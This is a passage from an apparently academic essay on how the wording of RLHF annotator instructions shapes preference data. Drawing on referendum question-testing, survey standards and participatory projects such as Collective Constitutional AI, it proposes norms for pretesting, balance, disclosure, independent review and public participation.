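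A language model that replaces annotators can't take over any of their responsibility. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that computer systems lack moral agency, so people who blame them are using them as scapegoats for whoever is responsible. However, an exploratory study, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), suggests that people may judge someone more leniently for a bad outcome if she delegated the task to a machine instead of a person. If that holds for AI feedback, replacing annotators could make it easier for designers to avoid blame while leaving them with a larger share of the responsibility.

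Designers would also have less excuse for not knowing how their wording affects the rankings. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking outputs with a language model costs about a tenth as much as paying people to do it. A designer can run the same comparisons with and without the word "friendly", starting the model afresh each time so that the first wording doesn't affect its answers to the second. With human annotators, she would need a second group or have to hope that the first had forgotten the original question.

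## Norms for framing choices

Testing a question with and without the word "friendly" takes little effort, but nothing obliges a designer to do it. Other fields that question the public have turned such checks into rules. In 1999 the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for constructed preferences. A plot of land has no single correct house, but a house built on it can still have faulty wiring. Similarly, two questions can lead people to different answers, neither of them the true one, and one of the questions can still be badly made. It might, for example, let people overlook something they care about or avoid a hard trade-off, which a careful questioner can help prevent.

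What counts as a fault depends on the purpose. A company that wants to predict which draft a hurried user will send should probably have its annotators read the drafts in a hurry too. Hurrying them would be a mistake if the company wants a considered view of how a chatbot should discuss religion.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, apply survey standards to RLHF. They describe it as a hybrid of survey research and content moderation, because it collects and combines people's judgments and also determines what a model may say. They find that current pipelines fall short of survey standards in construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to), in defining the population, and in how developers combine and interpret the answers. RLHF also builds its moderation rules deep into a system, where outsiders can hardly examine them. Their evidence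 includes a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, which cannot reveal everything the company does.

Polling and moderation, the two halves of this hybrid, need different rules. A pollster who tells respondents what a good answer looks like ruins the poll, but a moderator has to give such instructions. Six norms from surveys, valuation studies and referendums could still serve as basic standards for AI developers, as long as developers apply each one where it fits.

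### Test the wording before using it

In 2010 the British government planned a referendum on giving the Welsh Assembly more power to make laws. The Electoral Commission, an independent body, tested the draft question and reported the results in *Referendum on law-making powers of the National Assembly for Wales* (2010). Members of the public answered the question as if they were voting, marked any words they found difficult and explained what they thought it meant. Some thought "devolved areas", the policy fields that the Assembly dealt with, meant "deprived areas" or "developing areas". A few who had understood the issue beforehand began to doubt themselves after reading the question. Even so, a large majority voted as they intended.

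An AI developer could run the same test by asking a dozen annotators to explain what "harmless" means in its instructions. Many developers apparently don't. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of slides from a course run under the name of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, describes how annotators are commonly trained. They get a PDF of instructions and start work immediately, with no feedback or chance to ask questions, and quality checks come after the data are collected.

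A question can be clear and still push people towards one answer. The Welsh research studied how people understood the question, not how they would vote, so it couldn't measure such a push. That takes a split sample, in which researchers randomly assign people different wordings. Valuation researchers also insist on pretesting. In 1993 a panel for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, included careful pretesting in its standards for surveys that put a money value on environmental damage. Robert Johnston and colleagues also recommended it in their 2017 guidance.

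Testing a question's wording brings recorded answers closer to what people already want if they have a settled view but misread the question. If they have no settled view, testing can only show how much the wording changes their answers.

The usual objection is cost. Lambert estimates that collecting good preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. If a dataset the size of NVIDIA's cost a million dollars, the 540 judgments needed to detect a shift from 45% to 57% would cost less than $5,000 at the same price per judgment. Delay may be the bigger problem. The Welsh assessment took about ten weeks, although that included consulting political parties and language experts.

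The designer still decides which wordings to test and what to do if they give different results. Testing can make it easier for her to steer the outcome, since she learns which wording favours which answer. She can guard against this by writing down, before testing, a rule for choosing a wording, such as picking the one that the fewest people misunderstand.

### Balance the options and allow "neither"

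In 2015 the UK government proposed to ask voters, "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". The Electoral Commission (2015) had a research agency test the question in five focus groups, 24 long interviews and 65 shorter ones. People found it easy to understand, and the Commission judged it "not significantly leading". But some participants and campaigners thought it biased, because it mentioned only remaining and made "Yes" the answer for the status quo. The Commission feared that people who wanted to leave would not accept a vote to remain as legitimate. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question, and replacing "Yes" and "No" with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted the change.

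The rejected question was one of two that the Commission had suggested in 2013. LSE's *The Electoral Commission's advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* quotes the Commission's finding that some perceived bias remained in every "Yes" or "No" version that made clear the UK was already a member. The Commission had been unable to test the other suggestion fully, so it offered both.

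The new question treated the options more symmetrically, but it is uncertain whether it also changed people's answers. Number Cruncher Politics' *UK EU referendum* compares two polls that tested the old wording against something close to the new one. YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) reports a different comparison, between two yes/no questions, one about remaining and the other about leaving.

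| Poll | Wordings compared | Lead for staying in, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ICM, May 2015 | "Yes" or "No" against naming both options | 18, then 10 |
| ComRes, June 2015 | "Yes" or "No" against naming both options | 27, then 18 |
| YouGov, June 2015 | "Yes" to remaining against "Yes" to leaving | 7, then 8 |

If ICM and ComRes each tested each wording on about 500 people, the change in the lead has a margin of error of around 11 points either way. Neither poll would then establish an effect by itself, though their similar results are suggestive. YouGov had over 2,300 people per wording, which gives a margin of about five points, and found almost no effect. The results are compatible if the word "Yes" gave neither side much of an advantage but leaving one option unmentioned did.

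Leave won in 2016 by 3.8 points, which is less than the shift in either of the first two polls. This doesn't show that the new question decided the referendum, because the polls came a year earlier, before a campaign in which voters heard both options constantly. Even if the shift was real, we can't tell whether the old question had inflated support for staying or the new one reduced it, because there is no frame-free figure to compare them with.

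As with the town's open sports field, treating the options in a referendum question equally doesn't guarantee equal effects. Renwick and Hazell, in *The EU Referendum Bill raises important questions*, accept that the new question doesn't seem to push voters in the polling station either way, but think it may have tilted the campaign. "Leave" worked well in a slogan, and two campaign groups had already put it in their names. "Remain" was less useful, and the main group on that side called itself Britain Stronger in Europe.

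Balance also means letting annotators reject both answers or say they don't know. The NOAA panel wanted surveys to offer a "no answer" option next to "yes" and "no", and to ask anyone who chose it why. They might be roughly indifferent, need more information, or object to deciding the matter this way. A developer should treat these cases differently too, because indifference is a kind of preference and an objection to the criterion is a complaint about the designer's work.

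Later research has made it less clear that surveys should offer a way to decline to answer. Richard Carson and colleagues found in 1998 that adding a "would not vote" option hardly changed the results of a valuation survey if researchers counted those who chose it as voting against. In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues found that "no opinion" options tended to attract people who put in less effort, and that offering them did not improve the quality of the remaining answers. Such options can therefore exclude real opinions as well as answers from people who have none.

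Offering a "don't know" option reduces the number of usable judgments. If a fifth of annotators choose it, a company that needs 1,000 usable judgments has to pay for 1,250. The designer must also decide how to count the "don't know" answers. Suppose 48 members of a panel of 100 want a chatbot to discuss a topic, 32 don't, and 20 don't know. Then 60% of those with an opinion are in favor, but less than half of the panel is.

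### Report how the results change

A referendum needs one question, but a company collecting annotations can use several and publish the result for each. In the Friday example, it would report that the short message got 57% with the sentence about busy users and 45% without it. Outsiders can then see which answers change with the framing.

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a dataset for such checks needs repeated items, randomised order, equivalent items in varied wording, and several items meant to measure the same quality. Comparing answers to items meant to measure the same quality can reveal whether annotators agree on what "helpful" means. If annotators want different things, developers might personalise the chatbot, but if they only understand the word differently, developers should rewrite the question.

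Splitting a fixed number of judgments across several wordings makes each estimate less precise. A thousand judgments under one wording give a margin of error of about three percentage points, while 500 under each of two wordings give margins of about 4.4 points. The designer could also make her results look more robust than they are by testing two nearly identical sentences. A better comparison would include a wording proposed by someone who expects a different result.

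This norm is especially useful in training, because a designer doesn't have to treat every comparison alike. If the same answer wins under every wording, she can train on that result with some confidence. If the winner changes, she can leave the pair out, collect more considered judgments, or train the model to give different answers in different situations, as with the wasps' nest. She again has to choose among these options, but critics can see that she made a choice.

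### Disclose instructions and interfaces

The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose the exact wording and presentation of the questions behind any result they publish, along with anything shown to respondents beforehand that might reasonably be expected to influence their answers. The NOAA panel wanted every report of a valuation survey to reproduce the questionnaire, including the order of the questions.

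For RLHF, an equivalent disclosure would cover the guidelines, screenshots of the interface, the examples used to train annotators, and the rules for excluding annotators or their judgments. It should also include answers to annotators' questions about hard cases, because these add to the instructions. Chalkidis finds that companies usually describe the format of the task, such as comparing or rating answers, but say much less about how they choose and train annotators. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that current disclosure isn't enough for outsiders to judge whether a deployed system reflects a range of values.

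Companies can object that publishing the questions they ask annotators would give away trade secrets. Chalkidis accepts that preference data is a company's intellectual property and can give it an advantage over competitors. That is a fair reason not to publish a dataset that cost millions of dollars, but a weaker reason to hide the questions. Hundreds or thousands of annotators have already read them, often through a vendor that may also work for the company's rivals. Some details deserve protection, such as guidelines on dangerous requests that spell out how to get around a safeguard. A company could show those passages only to an outside auditor and publish the rest.

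Another worry is that people who know how a company will use their answers can game the process. Suppose five panellists rate a proposed rule at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 out of 100, and the company adopts any rule that averages above 55. The average is 50, so the rule fails. If the panellist who gave 60 says 100 instead, the average rises to 58 and the rule passes. The company could use the median, which is 50 in both cases. It could also wait to publish its wording until it has finished collecting answers, which would make gaming harder while still letting critics see the wording eventually.

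Disclosure by itself does little to make a question neutral, because a company can publish a slanted instruction and keep using it. But disclosure makes it easier for outsiders to check whether the company chose the frame to favour an outcome, and it lets them run the same comparison with a different instruction.

### The publicity condition

A designer can publish an instruction without being able to justify it. Immanuel Kant argued that it is unjust to act on a principle affecting other people's rights if the principle could not survive being made public. John Rawls developed a similar idea, which Thaler and Sunstein borrowed for nudges, arguing that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens. Applied to elicitation, this publicity condition means that a frame is acceptable only if the designer could defend it openly to the people it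 influences.

The condition rules out the clearest cases of manipulation, such as preselecting an answer and relying on tired annotators to leave it selected. A designer can apply the condition before collecting any data.

It doesn't determine which acceptable frame she should use. She could openly defend either reminder in the wasps' nest example, although they lead to different winners.

A designer can also pass this test with a self-interested reason if she is open about it. A company that prefers cautious answers because it fears lawsuits could tell its annotators so. Whether that defence is good enough depends on who hears it. The annotators may not mind, since they are doing a job, but users who get vague answers about their health might. The frame also influences these users, so the designer needs a defence she could offer them too.

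Sunstein (2018) reports in *Misconceptions about nudges* that telling people about a default and the reasons for it generally doesn't seem to weaken its effect. It may even strengthen the effect for some people, because they take the default as a recommendation. These findings concern defaults rather than instructions to annotators. If they carry over, designers have less excuse for secrecy, since openness won't usually make their instructions less effective, though it also won't free annotators from the instructions' influence.

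The condition's biggest weakness is that it requires only that a designer could defend her question in public. She has to imagine the audience, and may imagine one that is easy to persuade. Sunstein wants government nudges to be subject to actual transparency, public debate and independent monitoring. Designers need similar checks, because otherwise the condition tests only their own confidence.

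### Have someone independent review the framing

The *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* requires the Electoral Commission to consider the wording of any referendum question specified in a bill and publish its views on whether voters can understand the question. The Commission reads this duty broadly and suggests changes to language, structure and framing. It can't change the substance of the question or impose its view on framing, and Parliament made the final decision on the EU referendum question. But a government that ignores the published advice has to explain why.

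The reviewer could be a survey researcher outside the team that trains the model, or an outside body. The reviewer should see the finished design, including the vendor's training and the colours on the screen, because several small influences can together produce a majority for one option. The reviewer also needs the results for any questions the company tried and dropped. Otherwise, the reviewer could approve a reasonable question without knowing that the company chose it from five because of the answers it produced.

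Independent review gives some assurance that nobody chose a frame to favour an outcome. It can also improve symmetry, as it did in 2015. But framing is harder to separate from substance in annotation than in a referendum. A reviewer who may only comment on framing would have to decide whether replacing "helpful" with "truthful" improves the wording or changes the policy. If she treats every criterion as policy, she won't examine the choice of criteria, which is the company's most influential choice.

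Reviewers are also open to lobbying. Renwick and Hazell report that the Electoral Commission received many public submissions about the EU referendum question in the day or two after UKIP, which wanted to leave, sent in its own. Some used the same or similar text. Labour, which supported membership, made no official submission. The Commission noted that the responses weren't necessarily representative of the public, but it also cited the number of people who had objected to a "Yes" or "No" question. Renwick and Hazell suggest that when only one side argues its case, a reviewer should investigate further, for example by consulting experts on campaigning.

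That is good advice for AI companies, whose critics vary even more in how well organised they are. A reviewer can weigh the arguments in a hundred identical letters once and test for the alleged bias with a split sample. But the company still decides who reviews its work, how much time they get and whether to follow their advice. A reviewer it can dismiss at will offers much less protection than a public body with a duty to publish.

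### Let those affected help to set the questions

Under all the norms so far, professionals write the questions. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, took a different approach and invited about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 each. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles and compared it with one trained on principles its staff had written.

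Participants could raise concerns that no employee had thought of, which annotators comparing two answers can't do. But the organisers still made several framing decisions.

- **Seed statements.** They wrote the statements that participants saw at the start. These showed people what a suitable contribution looked like, and had longer than later ones to collect votes.
- **Moderation.** They removed some contributions, including duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or unsuitable. Removing nonsense is uncontroversial, but deciding what is relevant to a chatbot's behaviour can be a matter of policy.
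- **Selection.** They favoured statements with support across different groups of voters. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also drops questions on which people disagree.
- **Translation.** They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for comparing responses.

Translating the public's statements into instructions for choosing between responses gave the organisers a good deal of discretion. Suppose the public agrees that "AI should be honest about what it doesn't know". One editor turns this into "Choose the response that admits more uncertainty", and another into "Choose the response whose confidence best fits the evidence". The first version, unlike the second, rewards hedging even when the answer is obvious, much as OpenAI's instruction about epistemic humility seems to have done.

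Anthropic estimated that the public's principles and its own overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the one trained on Anthropic's, and was about as capable. This is encouraging evidence that a company can use public input without ruining its product. But these results can't show how much the principles reflect the public's views and how much they reflect the organisers' choices. To test that, someone would have to repeat the exercise with different seed statements and editors and see how much the principles changed.

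In 2025, OpenAI instead asked over 1,000 people from around the world to judge answers to prompts on sensitive topics, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It changed the document in some places where the two differed, and released the data. Judging concrete answers is easier than writing principles, and people may have clearer views about the answers. But OpenAI kept more control over the agenda, since it supplied the prompts and treated participants' preferences more as evidence than as binding decisions when it chose which changes to adopt.

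Coyne sees Collective Constitutional AI as a mixture of the two. When a representative group chooses the principles, a language model that applies them extends that group's judgment rather than the designers', but only as far as the organisers faithfully translate the group's statements into principles. The organisers could check their translation by asking participants to approve the final principles as well as the original statements.

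Who should take part depends on the group's purpose. Coyne notes that if a company wants to know what harms people, a diverse group is more useful than a representative one, because those at risk may recognise harms that outsiders miss. Three wheelchair users could spot a flaw in a question about travel advice that a random sample of 100 would overlook. If the group is meant to have authority, it has to be representative, since nobody elected its members.

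Participation changes whose interests shape a question, but it doesn't make the question neutral in any of the five senses, because the people affected by a chatbot have interests of their own. It is also expensive and slow, and participants may know little about the subject, as the Welsh test showed with devolution. Recruiting a sample makes organised lobbying harder than it is in an open consultation, but the company has to decide whom to recruit and how to brief them.

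### Who frames the choice of frame?

Applying any norm requires further questions or instructions, and these have frames too. Someone has to ask the focus group whether a wording seems biased, and someone has to tell the panel what it is there to decide. If a designer needs a fair process to choose a frame, and another to choose that process, she can never begin.

Going up a level does often reduce the designer's influence, though. Suppose the short Friday message gets 57% of the votes under one instruction and 45% under another. A designer who picks the instruction herself can shift the share by 12 points. Suppose instead that a panel picks it, and has a 70% chance of picking the one that favours the short message if asked which is "fairer", but a 50% chance if asked which is "clearer". Whoever writes the panel's question can then shift the expected share by 0.2 × 12, or 2.4 points. If a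 second panel chooses between "fairer" and "clearer", and the wording of its question has an effect of the same size, whoever writes that question can shift the expected share by only about half a point.

These are averages, and in a particular case the single word "fairer" might determine the panel's decision and therefore the result. If a panel always followed the wording of its question, adding panels wouldn't reduce anyone's influence. The designer can test for this by wording the question differently for several panels.

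The regress is a decisive problem only for someone who wants a neutral starting point. A company with a more modest aim can stop reframing the question when further changes no longer alter the result. If the result keeps changing, somebody has to decide which frame to use and answer for that decision. Parliament decided for the EU question, and voters could remove its members. An executive usually decides for a chatbot, and neither annotators nor users can remove that person. The objection is therefore stronger against companies that claim public authority for their models than against those that present the choices as their own.

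### Choosing norms for each role

A company that applied all six norms to every question would waste money and sometimes defeat its own purpose. The norms that matter most depend on the annotators' role.

| Role | Most important norms | How to apply them |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Testing, disclosure | Check that annotators understand the policy. Publish it as the company's own. Let annotators pass hard cases back to the designers |
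| Evidence about facts | Testing, a "don't know" option | Use cases with known answers to find wordings that cause mistakes |
| Evidence about community views | Balance, a "don't know" option, results for each frame | Use split samples and publish the range |
| Authority | Balance, independent review, participation | Let people outside the company review or write the question before the vote |

Under extension, a company doesn't have to give the answers it disfavours an equal chance, but it owes annotators clear instructions and owes users an honest description of what it did.

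Framing needs the most care when a company uses people's answers as authority for a decision. In the panel of 100, 45 people want to allow a type of political answer, 40 want to block it and 15 agree with whatever the question proposes. The company could ask, "Should the chatbot give this answer or decline to give it?" If the 15 then split evenly, allowing the answer wins by about five votes. An outside reviewer might object that "decline" sounds more polite than "refuse", and the winner might change again when the company tests both words. In that case the company could let the panel hear both wordings and discuss them, which reduced framing effects in Druckman's experiments. If the result still depends on the wording, the panel hasn't given the company a mandate either way. The company can make the decision itself, but it shouldn't say that the public made it.
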